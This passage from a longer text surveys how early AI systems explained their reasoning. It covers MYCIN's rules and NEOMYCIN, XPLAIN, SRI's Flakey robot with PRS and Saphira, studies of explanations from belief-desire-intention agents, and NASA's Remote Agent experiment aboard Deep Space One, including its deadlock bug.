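MYCIN stored only the first and last lines. The first two arrows are facts about the body. The third is a judgement that people do not want black teeth, and the fourth turns that judgement into advice. A program that writes the rule in first-order logic, as ∀p (age(p) < 8 → ¬prescribe(tetracycline, p)), would leave out the same three middle lines, and its proof trace would too, because the program never uses them.

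The steps are missing because they are the same for every child, so MYCIN can apply the rule without checking them. Clancey found that doctors who followed such rules often couldn't justify them either, or did so slowly and tentatively. In another example, from Wallis and Shortliffe, MYCIN's rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, an antibiotic of another class, did not mention that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

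Knowing the reason for a rule can change the decision as well as the explanation. A doctor who knows that this rule exists to prevent dark teeth can break it when a child has an infection that may be fatal, because saving the child matters more. MYCIN could not make this exception because its rule did not connect the ban to teeth.

A justification has no natural stopping point, since one could always go on to ask which molecules bind the drug and under what conditions. Clancey suggested that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with a pattern they already know, and most people are satisfied to hear about the drug's effect on teeth. He tried this idea on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. A small program restated each rule as part of a general story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program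 explained a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis by saying that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

Clancey thought diagnosis would get worse if MYCIN had to reason through causal steps written into its rules. Doctors cannot observe most of those steps, and they often infer how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it. He concluded that a program should store the causal knowledge alongside the working rules, even though the two partly repeat each other. MYCIN could store a written justification with each rule, but it could only print that text, not reason with it.

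### Strategy in the order of the rules

MYCIN's strategy was also implicit in its rules. The rule about alcoholism has five conditions. The fourth is that the patient is over 17, and the fifth is that the patient is an alcoholic. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but it determined what MYCIN asked first. Age came before alcoholism so that MYCIN would not ask doctors whether a small child drank, but the rule did not record that purpose.

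The first three conditions are that the infection is meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available, and that the meningitis is bacterial. Because of this order, MYCIN establishes the general kind of disease before the particular kind. Clancey had to work out this plan by drawing diagrams of how the rules called one another. MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis before bacteria.

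Some of the order in which MYCIN asked its questions had no purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had entered the rules. It could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 came before rule 543. A student who took this order as a model of medical reasoning would learn something that no doctor had intended.

Davis had already made some strategy explicit through *meta-rules*, which are rules about which rules to use. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule recommended trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. This meta-rule omits the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first. With a separate meta-rule for each disease, MYCIN would apply the principle many times, but the principle itself would not be written anywhere in the program.

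Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reworked version of MYCIN that separated diagnostic strategy from medical knowledge. One of its meta-rules, which follows a rule for common causes, is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". The meta-rule mentions no disease. A separate classification lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, including gram-negative rods and listeria. When the program hypothesizes bacterial meningitis, it looks up that list, adds those causes to its hypotheses and investigates each in turn. If a user asks why it is considering listeria, the program now has a general reason available: listeria is an unusual cause, and unusual causes come after common ones.

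Rebuilding the rules in this way took many hours with the people who had written them. It also left some strategy implicit. The order of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules made the program compare diseases at the same level before looking at subtypes, but no rule stated that preference. Clancey ordered some other meta-rules arbitrarily because he had no theory of which should come first. Further rules could order the meta-rules, but some procedure would have to apply those further rules too.

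### A program that kept its own derivation

NEOMYCIN made strategy explicit but did not give the causal reasons for the medical rules. In *XPLAIN: A System for Creating and Explaining Expert Consulting Programs* (1983), William Swartout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that a program cannot justify its code if the reasoning that led to the code exists only in the programmer's head. His system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it did so.

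Swartout tested the idea by recreating part of an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. XPLAIN started with two kinds of knowledge. The *domain model* contained facts about how the body works, and the *domain principles* were general methods for achieving goals. Simplified, the material for one example is:

```
Domain model
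  low potassium in the blood    causes  increased automaticity
  high calcium in the blood     causes  increased automaticity
  more digitalis                causes  increased automaticity
  increased automaticity        may cause  ventricular fibrillation
  ventricular fibrillation      is dangerous

Domain principle
  goal:    anticipate the toxicity of a drug
  applies: when a finding and the drug both cause the same dangerous change
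  method:  if the finding is present, reduce the dose;
           otherwise keep the dose as it is
```

Automaticity is the tendency of heart cells to fire on their own, and ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic heartbeat that can kill within minutes.

XPLAIN's automatic programmer began with the goal of giving digitalis safely and broke it into smaller goals. One was to anticipate toxicity, which matches the principle. The programmer then searched the domain model for findings that fit the principle's condition. Low potassium fits because it increases automaticity, as digitalis does, so the programmer wrote code that checks potassium and lowers the dose if it is low. High calcium fits for the same reason, so the programmer added a similar check. XPLAIN stored the principle and the facts that led to each piece of code.

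When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor asks why, it can answer by tracing back through that record. It explains that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity and will reduce the dose if potassium is low, because low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. A hand-written program might give the same advice, but its code would contain only the instruction to check potassium and reduce the dose if it is low.

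Unlike MYCIN's printed notes, this justification is faithful, because XPLAIN built the code from the reasons given. If someone deletes the fact about calcium and has XPLAIN write the program again, the calcium check disappears, whereas deleting the text beside one of MYCIN's rules would not change its advice. By his 1993 article, Clancey had come to regard justifications for rules like MYCIN's as design rationales that people supply afterwards. They help a later reader interpret and improve a rule, but they do not prove it correct.

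XPLAIN's record also lacks a derivation of the domain principle, so a doctor who asks why the program does not give the patient potassium instead will find no answer in the material above.

### Whether an explanation should persuade

MYCIN's developers wanted explanations partly to win doctors over. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists persuasion and acceptance among the reasons for explanations, separately from understanding. It also reports a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. The survey recorded only what doctors said they wanted, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have changed their minds.

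L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson tested that with a different profession in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). Twenty practising auditors judged the conclusions of a simulated expert system and saw three kinds of explanation: a trace of the rules, a justification of the reasoning, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their views most. This fits Clancey's finding that a list of rules leaves out what people want to know. Because the system was simulated, the study measured how each kind of explanation affected the auditors, not whether the explanations accurately described a system's reasoning.

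Persuasion is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, because bad explanations can persuade too. Clancey reports that teachers had long told medical students that low sugar in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited the explanation, yet it still helps students remember the sign. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

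It would be better to measure whether explanations help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but this would not establish faithfulness, since a made-up reason might also help. Testing faithfulness requires changing the stated reason and checking whether the program's behaviour changes too, as it does when someone removes the calcium fact from XPLAIN.

### Objectives without a stored reason

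A doctor who kept typing WHY would eventually reach MYCIN's main goal, to determine the best therapy. The history tree showed that this goal led to the question on the screen, but it contained no reason for the goal and no definition of "best".

MYCIN's standards for what was best lay partly in rules, such as the one about tetracycline, and partly in the certainty factors. When MYCIN reported "suggestive evidence" for an organism, a doctor would read the certainty factor as a measure of likelihood, but an expert might have set it higher because missing that organism would be dangerous. The developers write that they could in principle have kept likelihood and danger separate, but that this would have required more precision than their experts were willing or able to give.

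Another part of MYCIN's operative objective came from a cut-off. MYCIN disregarded any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less. If two rules each supported streptococcus at 0.1, the second removed a tenth of the doubt left by the first, giving 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, and MYCIN stopped considering streptococcus. The developers had introduced the cut-off mainly to shorten consultations. Convenience was therefore part of that objective, though it appeared in no medical rule and no answer to WHY would have revealed it.

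A trace can show that an agent used a goal. To explain why the goal is a good one, the agent needs a justification that somebody has stored separately. That justification is faithful only if it also affects what the agent does. For the dangerously ill child, MYCIN would have needed sentences stating that the ban on tetracycline protects the child's teeth and that saving the child's life matters more, and a procedure that used both to choose the drug.

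## Flakey and the Procedural Reasoning System

MYCIN only gave advice, so it could wait for the doctor's next answer. A robot has to act while things change around it, so researchers at SRI moved away from planning every action in advance. Their robot Flakey, first built in 1984, was a successor to Shakey. It was an octagonal cylinder about a metre high, with two driven wheels and twelve sonar sensors.

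Flakey is the first working example LeBouthillier named, but he wrote only that it had "demonstrated some advanced reasoning capabilities". In the decade after 1985, SRI ran several control programs on Flakey that differed widely in how much reasoning they did.

### A library of procedures

*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled the robot Flakey in an imaginary space station. In the scenario, an astronaut asks Flakey for a wrench. On the way, Flakey notices a warning light for one of the station's jets, works out that the fault is more urgent, deals with it and then goes back to fetching the wrench.

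Georgeff and Lansky thought that planners like STRIPS were badly suited to such work. These programs finished the whole plan before the robot moved, however urgent the situation, and the search could take a very long time. Much of the information a plan needs also arrives only while the agent is carrying it out. Like McCarthy, they used the example of a trip to the airport, where the driver finds out on the road which lane to take.

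PRS keeps four kinds of data:

- *Beliefs* are facts in first-order logic, such as which rooms open onto which corridor.
- *Goals* describe behaviour over a stretch of time. The agent may have to achieve a condition, test it, or keep it true throughout.
- *Procedures* make up the plan library. Each has a condition that determines when to use it and a body that consists mostly of further goals.
- *Intentions* are the procedures that the agent has started and not yet finished, stacked in order.

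Two of Flakey's procedures, in plain English and much simplified, are:

```
GO-TO
  use when:  the goal is to reach somebody's office
  steps:     look up the office and the robot's present room
             say that it is planning
             plan a path
             achieve: the robot has left its present room
             achieve: the robot has followed the path

LEAVE-ROOM
  use when:  the goal is to have left a room
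  steps:     go to the door
             drive out into the hall
             record which hall the robot is in
```

When Flakey receives the goal of reaching an office, the PRS interpreter compares this goal with the conditions in the library, finds GO-TO and puts it on the stack. It then carries out the steps of GO-TO in order. The fourth step is itself a goal, so the interpreter searches the library again, finds LEAVE-ROOM and puts it on top of GO-TO. When LEAVE-ROOM is finished, the interpreter removes it and continues with the last step of GO-TO.

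New beliefs can also trigger procedures. If the jet light comes on while Flakey is leaving the room, the interpreter can start the procedure for jet faults and return to the journey later. When several procedures fit or two goals conflict, the interpreter can use *metalevel* procedures, which deal with the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. This is possible because the database may contain sentences such as (goal g), which is true if g is one of the agent's current goals. The hospital robot needed sentences like this to drop a cancelled delivery.

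In the tests, Flakey planned a path, left its room and drove through hallways to its destination. It avoided obstacles and stopped when they blocked its way completely. A person simulated the jet fault at a keyboard, and PRS interrupted its other work to diagnose the fault using NASA's actual procedures for the space shuttle. In the imagined scenario, the robot would also explain to the astronaut why it could not bring the wrench, but Georgeff and Lansky do not report that Flakey did this.

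### Why PRS was fast

Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at each step and a job takes five steps. A planner with no guidance may have to examine 100,000 (10⁵) sequences. With a library of 50 procedures, PRS makes at most 50 comparisons for the goal and 50 more for each subgoal, and the robot can start moving before PRS has chosen the later procedures.

But PRS did not plan from first principles, so somebody had to have foreseen each situation and written a procedure for it. Suppose the door is shut and Flakey could open it by pushing. Given descriptions of pushing and driving, STRIPS could combine the two into a plan, but PRS could get out only if its library had a procedure for shut doors. If someone deleted LEAVE-ROOM, and no other procedure served the same goal, Flakey would stay in the room even with the door open, although it could still drive and turn.

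The one small exception was a procedure that worked out Flakey's route from facts about how rooms and corridors connect, so nobody had to store a route for every pair of rooms. Georgeff and Lansky did not claim more than this. They wrote that agents get many plans by being told, by learning or through training, and that a robot should ideally have both such plans and the ability to build new ones.

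PRS also did little logical inference. To find Ann's office, it matched the pattern office(ann, X) against its stored facts and read off X, which is closer to looking up an answer than to proving it. However, *Procedural Knowledge* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1986) gave PRS's procedures two meanings: each procedure states what certain steps achieve, and it also tells the agent how to achieve it. SHRDLU's methods had only the second meaning, so SHRDLU could not easily use them to answer questions.

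### A competition and a television programme

In July 1992 Flakey came second in a robot competition held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, behind the University of Michigan's CARMEL. *CARMEL vs. Flakey* (Congdon, Huber and colleagues, 1993), a joint account by the two teams, describes three 20-minute stages in an arena about 21 metres across. The robots had to roam without hitting anything, then find ten poles among boxes, then visit three poles in an order the judges chose. Flakey impressed the judges with its obstacle avoidance. It found eight poles but counted one twice. It took about 11 minutes to visit its three poles, while CARMEL took just over three minutes.

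The teams called CARMEL "sensing-rich" and Flakey "cognitively-rich". CARMEL's camera could identify a pole 12 metres away, so it needed little strategy. Flakey's sonar reached only about two metres, so it followed the walls around the arena and then made trips into the middle. SRI's researchers, not Flakey, devised this strategy and wrote it as a *finite-state machine*, a fixed table of which activity follows which event. One entry made Flakey check any possible pole it detected during its first circuit. They had Flakey follow the walls partly because it used them to keep track of its position, but the table did not contain that reason.

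Flakey's most ambitious performance was for the television series *Scientific American Frontiers*, whose producers asked SRI in 1994 to show what robots might do in future. Konolige and Myers (1996) report in *The Saphira Architecture for Autonomous Mobile Robots* that the team had six weeks to prepare and one day for the demonstration. The presenter, Alan Alda, who knew nothing about robotics, led Flakey through the corridors and told it who worked in each office. In its most complicated task, Flakey went to Karen's office to fetch a report, found that she was not there, asked John where she was, got the report from her and delivered it.

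Flakey's software, Saphira, divided this work among several programs. Some interpreted sensor readings and kept a map of corridors and doorways, which Flakey had built by exploring and the researchers had corrected by hand. When Flakey was following someone who disappeared around a corner, Saphira estimated where the person was and kept looking there, though it could not tell one person from another.

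*Fuzzy rules* controlled the robot's movements. In ordinary logic, "the way ahead on the left is blocked" is either true or false. In Saphira it could have any value from 0 to 1. An obstacle 10 centimetres away gave 1, a clear metre gave 0, and distances in between gave values in between. One rule was to turn right if the way was blocked on the front left but not on the right. Saphira averaged the outputs of all the active rules, giving more weight to those that were more important or more relevant at the time. For example, if the rules for following a corridor called for going straight on, and the rules for avoiding obstacles called for a 20-degree turn and had three times the weight, the robot would turn 15 degrees.

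The layer above these rules was PRS-Lite, a symbolic controller of fewer than 500 lines of Lisp, based loosely on PRS. It had no database of beliefs and did not choose among procedures, because Konolige and Myers had feared these features would make it too slow. They later found there was time to spare and suggested adding both. Flakey found its routes by searching its map. The procedure for finding Karen was simple enough that the researchers wrote it themselves.

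First-order logic therefore played only a small part in what Flakey did. It was most prominent in 1987, when PRS stored its beliefs in first-order notation. The 1992 robot used state tables and fuzzy rules, and the 1994 robot used fuzzy rules, map search and ready-made procedures. SRI's researchers did use a many-valued logic to prove, under certain assumptions, that blending two behaviours serves the goals of both, but the robot did not carry out that proof itself.

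### Reading the intentions

An agent of this kind can still say a good deal about itself, because its goals and intentions are data that another program can read. PRS-Lite updated a display of Flakey's intentions on every cycle, so that an observer could see why the robot was acting as it was. During one delivery, the display showed this chain, given here without the programs that monitored for failures:

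```
Deliver-Object
  Plan-And-Execute
    Follow-Path
      Corridor-To-Junction
        Follow-To-Target
          Follow, Orient, Keep-Off
```

Reading the chain of intentions from the bottom up answers a series of "why" questions, as SHRDLU's record did. Flakey is turning to face a target because it has to reach that target to get from the corridor to a junction on its path, and it is following the path to deliver something. These answers would be faithful because the chain was current and PRS-Lite used the same intentions to control the robot.

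However, the chain could not explain Flakey's exact direction. In the example above, the robot turned 15 degrees because of the weights, which were not part of any intention. The chain also lacked some of the goals. Georgeff and Lansky write that facts alone triggered PRS's procedures for obstacles and emergencies, and that a goal such as "remain safe" was only implicit in them. If someone had asked why Flakey swerved, the program would have found the procedure and the fact that triggered it, but no stored goal of staying safe.

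Flakey could also fail to carry out an order without explaining why. If told to go forward when it was facing a wall, it turned away and moved about a metre, because avoiding collisions took priority. Konolige and Myers admitted that it would be smarter for Flakey to recognise that it could not obey and say so, but the program did not check whether a command was possible.

### What people want to hear

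Researchers have since built programs that generate explanations from the data of belief-desire-intention agents. The 2020 review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* describes an early method by Maaike Harbers and colleagues. The agent keeps a log of its actions, beliefs and goals, and when someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals behind it. One use was in training, where the explanations could show trainees that they had misjudged what a simulated character knew or wanted.

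In *Do You Get It?* (2010), Joost Broekens, Harbers and colleagues had 30 people rate the usefulness and naturalness of three kinds of explanation for an agent's actions. The kind they rated highest depended on the action.

People also explain their actions by what they value, for example by saying they walked because the bus is unpleasant. Michael Winikoff and colleagues call such reasons *valuings* and added them to the beliefs and desires that an agent can cite. When Winikoff and Galina Sidorenko surveyed people for *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (2023), respondents were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. They also found evidence that explanations with only one factor were too short.

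*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) examines when people want a robot to explain its actions and what the explanation should contain. In one example, a user asks a kitchen robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is next to the table with the cups, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Thirty-three students and staff from several academic institutions read about surprising actions like this one, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated six kinds of explanation.

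| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3. If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one a level up.

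The low score for the high-level goal suggests that an agent could easily state its objective truthfully without helping the user. A user who has just asked for the cups to be put in the dishwasher already knows the goal, and wants to know why the robot is starting with the door. The study measured only how useful people thought the explanations were, and they judged written descriptions and a still picture rather than a working robot.

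Winikoff's 2026 study of contrastive answers also suggests that more explanation is not always better. It found some evidence that contrastive answers increased people's trust in the system, their confidence that it was correct and their sense of understanding it. But in some situations, people who received a full explanation did worse on such measures than people who received none. Because people can feel they understand a system when they don't, the study leaves open whether the answers helped them predict the agent's behavior or notice its mistakes.

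### Whose reasons are they?

One objection to these explanations is that the author of a stored procedure, rather than the robot, did the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues' robot opens the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door while holding cups. A planner working from first principles would derive this order from the fact that opening the door requires a free hand. With a plan library, the author works out the order and writes it into the procedure. The robot can give the reason only if the author has also stored it.

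Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that looks for such reasons in the conditions attached to the current plan and to the intentions above it. It can find that the robot needs a free hand if the conditions mention this, but it finds nothing if the plan's author only put the steps in the right order. The shuttle procedures had the same limitation. PRS could identify the check it was making and the fault it was diagnosing, but it could not give NASA's reason for making one check before another unless somebody had stored it. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline also lacked its justification.

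Stored values can supply some of the missing reasons. In Winikoff's coffee example, kitchen coffee is free but poor, while shop coffee is good but expensive. If the agent stores these facts with a preference for saving money over quality, and uses them to choose, it can truthfully explain that it went to the kitchen because the coffee there is free. One can check this explanation by reversing the preference and seeing whether the agent goes to the shop instead. But such values explain why the agent chose one procedure over another, not why a procedure has its particular steps.

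An agent can avoid more of the objection by building its own plans. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) specifies an agent that plans by *abduction*, which here means looking for actions that would bring about the goal. In one example, a traveller's software assistant has to get him a US visa. The application requires a US address, so the assistant arranges a hotel in Denver. It stores its goals in a tree that shows which goals serve which others, so it has a record of why it needs the hotel.

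Kakas and colleagues also write the agent's method for choosing goals as logical rules with priorities. Similar rules determine when it observes, plans and acts, which most agent programs fix in their code. The agent therefore has sentences describing part of its own decision procedure. Because these sentences control what it does, they cannot become outdated as a separate description could. Kakas and colleagues wanted people to be able to check a program against its specification, but an agent could also use the sentences to explain its choices. People still have to write the priorities, and the agent can justify a priority only if they have stored a reason for it.

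## Remote Agent aboard Deep Space One

NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote Remote Agent, LeBouthillier's other working example. In May 1999 it twice took control of much of Deep Space One, a probe NASA had launched the previous October to test new technologies, including an ion engine. Remote Agent went further than Flakey in two ways. It built plans from descriptions of individual activities, where Flakey mostly used ready-made procedures, and it diagnosed faults from a model of how the spacecraft worked.

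Engineers normally control a spacecraft by sending it a list of commands with a time for each. Remote Agent received goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the developers' own account, gives only two: spend an hour a day working out the probe's position, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

### Planner, executive and Livingstone

The *planner* turned goals into a schedule. It kept a *timeline* for each thing that could change, such as the state of the engine or the direction in which the probe pointed. Its model listed the values that each timeline could have and what each value required. Three entries, put into English and simplified, are:

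```
engine thrusts along heading H
  before and after:  engine on standby
  throughout:        probe points along H
  uses:              2,416 watts

probe points at X
  before:  a turn to X
  after:   a turn away from X

probe turns from X to Y
  before:  probe points at X
  after:   probe points at Y
```

Suppose the probe points at the Earth and the goal is to thrust. The planner puts a period of thrusting on the engine's timeline, with standby before and after it. Thrusting requires the probe to point along H, so the planner adds a period of pointing, which requires a turn from the Earth to H. The planner also checks that the solar panels can supply 2,416 watts on top of everything else in use. If it cannot satisfy a constraint, it goes back to its most recent choice and tries another.

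Nobody had stored the sequence "turn, then thrust", so the planner had to derive it from first principles. It reasoned about durations and power as well as the preconditions and effects that STRIPS used. Some of its knowledge came from other programs. The planner had to schedule photographs of asteroids to fix the probe's position, and the navigation software supplied the list of asteroids to photograph, while the attitude software supplied the length of each turn.

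The plans were small, with 15 to 25 activities and 90 to 134 constraints, but each took 50 to 90 minutes to make on a slow processor that Remote Agent shared. The planner could also run out of time. When the developers shortened the experiment from six days to two, they removed the slack between activities, and the planner had to undo far more of its choices. It might have had to replan at any second of the two days, which gave 172,800 possible start times. The developers tested 88 of them, chosen around the times when the shape of the plan would change, and estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of all start times.

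The *executive* carried out the plan. It broke an activity such as "take navigation pictures" into single commands and checked that the camera stayed on throughout. Much like the Procedural Reasoning System, it used procedures that programmers had written, some with several methods for the same goal. Remote Agent therefore planned from first principles only down to the level of these procedures, as Shakey had.

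The third program, *Livingstone*, tracked the commands the executive sent, predicted what the sensors should report, and looked for a fault when the readings differed. The executive could then request a repair, and the plan continued if the repair worked in time. If no repair worked, the executive put the probe into a safe waiting state, discarded the rest of the plan and requested a new one from the planner. For anything more serious, the software would wait for help from Earth, according to the JPL press release *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

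### Diagnosing a switch

Livingstone's method is close to the one Reiter defined for circuits in 1987. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams published a similar method that year, which ranked possible diagnoses by probability. Williams later worked on Livingstone, and its search follows the one he and de Kleer published.

Suppose the executive sends a command to switch the camera off. One sensor reports the position of the switch, and another reports whether the camera is drawing current. A simplified model is:

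```
switch = off       ∧  position-sensor = working  →  position reads "off"
switch = off       ∧  current-sensor = working   →  current reads zero
switch = stuck-on  ∧  position-sensor = working  →  position reads "on"
switch = stuck-on  ∧  current-sensor = working   →  current reads above zero
position-sensor = stuck-on                       →  position reads "on"
```

If everything works, the position reading after the command should be "off" and the current reading should be zero. Suppose they are "on" and above zero. The position reading means that "switch = off" and "position-sensor = working" cannot both be true, and the current reading likewise rules out "switch = off" together with "current-sensor = working". A diagnosis has to give up at least one assumption from each pair, so either the switch has failed or both sensors have.

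Both answers meet Reiter's definition, since neither contains an unnecessary fault, but one is more probable. If each part fails once in a thousand commands (an invented figure) and the failures are independent, the chance of a failed switch is one in a thousand and that of two failed sensors is one in a million. Livingstone would therefore report that the switch is stuck on.

If the position reads "on" but the current reads zero, a stuck switch would explain the position reading only if the current sensor were also wrong. A stuck position sensor explains both readings with a single fault, so Livingstone would report that the sensor has failed and the switch has worked. It can reach this diagnosis because its model describes particular ways that components fail. In Reiter's adder, an abnormal gate could output anything, and an abnormal switch modelled the same way would fit these readings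 too.

Livingstone's models also gave nearly every component an "unknown" mode, which is consistent with any behaviour, so the program could conclude that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen. The mode has to be improbable, because otherwise the program would choose it as the diagnosis whatever it observed.

The real model contained 12 switches with seven modes each, so the switches alone had almost 14 billion combinations. Livingstone tested the most likely combination first, and whenever it found a conflict, it skipped every other combination that contained the same conflicting assumptions. It used the same search and model to choose repairs, looking for the least demanding commands that would produce the state the executive needed.

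### Why the model was propositional

*Modeling the Plant*, a University of Washington lecture slide on this kind of system, specifies the model in propositional logic. Each proposition assigns one value from a finite list to a variable, such as the mode of a switch.

Livingstone used propositional logic for speed. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams, 1996) describes it as making significant deductions in the loop between sensing something and responding to it. A propositional search can take very long in the worst case, but unlike a first-order search, it always ends. Bernard and colleagues point out that Livingstone's algorithms were sound and complete with respect to its models.

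In exchange, Livingstone could reason only about components that somebody had listed. Engineers could describe a type of component once and reuse the description, but Livingstone could not represent a statement about all switches, including unlisted ones. It also did no arithmetic with sensor readings. Other programs first sorted the readings into classes such as "high", "low" and "nominal". Livingstone could use the direction of the probe's drift to work out which thrusters might have failed, but it could not calculate how far the probe would drift.

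Bernard and colleagues saw an advantage in such rough models because engineers could write them early and rarely had to change them. The first principles were therefore engineers' summaries rather than physics. A switch can stick because excessive current has welded it shut or because its drive electronics have failed. Livingstone's model did not distinguish these causes if the remedy was the same, so neither could an explanation drawn from it.

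### A fault with two purposes

The developers had planned a 12-hour rehearsal followed by a six-day test. In March 1999 the managers of Deep Space One ruled out switching the camera off after each use, because they worried about the effects on its temperature. They also limited thrust to about 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid in July.

The developers responded with a two-day test. They had always intended to feed Remote Agent false readings to simulate a camera switch stuck on. They now left this simulated fault in place for both days, so that Remote Agent could never switch the camera off.

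If someone had asked why the camera was still on, Remote Agent's records would have supported only the answer that the switch was stuck. That explanation would have been faithful, because the new plan was based on it, but false, because the switch was fine and the engineers wanted the camera on. The limit on thrust also had a reason, the asteroid, but the goal as Bernard and colleagues give it mentions only the 12 hours.

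The planner also scheduled the simulated faults. Its model included a timeline for running special scripts, some of which produced the false readings. The planner had no information about what the scripts did.

### Monday and Tuesday

The project lost a week to an unrelated problem with the probe on 6 May, so the managers agreed to skip the rehearsal. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that a signal confirmed the start of the two-day test at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May.

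As the planner made its first plan, the developers saw it undo many more choices than it had in a ground test the day before, under conditions they thought were identical. The plan was correct. The probe's asteroid file differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort resembled the objections of people who distrust autonomous spacecraft.

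Remote Agent then tried to switch the camera off. The readings still showed it as on, and after several more attempts failed, the planner made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would use. Following this plan, Remote Agent turned the probe towards each asteroid, took the pictures, then turned the probe to the heading for thrust and started the engine.

The engine should have stopped by about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, but the executive had not sent the command. The probe and the rest of the software appeared healthy. Rayman (1999) writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, the mission's public diary, that the engineers sent commands to learn more about the software before doing anything that might change its state. They ended the test that afternoon. A backup command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, switched the engine off.

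### Two threads waiting for each other

The engineers found the cause on the same day. The probe sent a message for each significant event, so they could already see that Remote Agent was still running, that it had not abandoned its plan, and that more than one command was missing. The probe's replies to the engineers' own commands gave them further clues.

The fault lay in two of the executive's *threads*, parts of a program that run at the same time. Each thread waited for signals from the other. Before it went to sleep, a thread checked whether a new signal had already arrived. In outline, this is what went wrong:

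```
Thread A                              Thread B
checks for a signal: none yet
                                      sends a signal to A
                                      goes to sleep until A signals
goes to sleep until B signals
```

B's signal arrived after A had checked but before A went to sleep, so it did not wake A. Each thread then waited for a signal that only the other could send, which programmers call a *deadlock*. The remedy is to have A check and go to sleep within one *critical section*, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, so that no signal can arrive between the two steps.

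The error occurred only when the timing was exactly wrong, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. The developers wrote a correction, but the managers decided not to send it to the probe because it needed more testing. They did accept a new six-hour test of the uncorrected program, which the developers had designed and tried out overnight in about ten hours.

### Friday

On Friday 21 May the engineers simulated three faults. Rayman's next entry describes how Remote Agent handled them:

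| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| An electronics unit stopped working | Reactivated the unit |
| A sensor gave a false reading | Identified the sensor as faulty, not the device it measured |
| A small thruster stuck closed | Changed to a way of steering that did not need that thruster |

Livingstone could narrow the thruster fault only to a pair of valves. That was enough, because the same change of steering worked whichever valve had stuck.

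A real fault then occurred while Remote Agent was preparing the engine. The software connecting Remote Agent to the rest of the probe lost a message confirming one of the steps. Remote Agent's record of the engine's state became wrong, it stopped sending commands to the engine, and the engine never thrust that day. Remote Agent carried out the rest of the plan. The developers had known that it was vulnerable to lost messages and that repeating the readings at intervals would prevent the problem, but they had considered this outside the scope of the experiment.

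Nayak and colleagues report that Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives by Tuesday and all of them by Friday. Each objective was an ability to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board, replanning after a failure or rejecting a low-priority goal that it could not achieve. Remote Agent had to demonstrate each ability only once, so Friday's missing thrust did not lower the total. The results are good evidence that it could do these things on a real spacecraft, but they do not measure its reliability, since a software error disrupted both runs.

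### An error that engineers had seen before

Two years earlier, other researchers at Ames had found an error of the same kind in the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used SPIN, a *model checker*. A model checker tries every order in which threads can take their turns, whereas testing tries only some. This is practical only if the program has a manageable number of possible states, so in 1997 the researchers spent about 12 person-weeks rewriting part of the executive by hand as a simplified model, reducing about 3,000 lines to 500. SPIN then took at most 20 seconds to check a version of the model.

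The checks revealed five errors. One was in a thread that monitored for broken conditions, such as a device that had switched off when a task needed it on. The thread checked for changes and went to sleep if it found none, so it missed any change that occurred after the check but before the sleep. The researchers suggested putting the check and the sleep in a critical section.

The executive still flew with the same mistake in another part of its code. Programmers wrote that part after the 1997 study had ended, and the study was meant to try out the technique, not to approve the software for flight.

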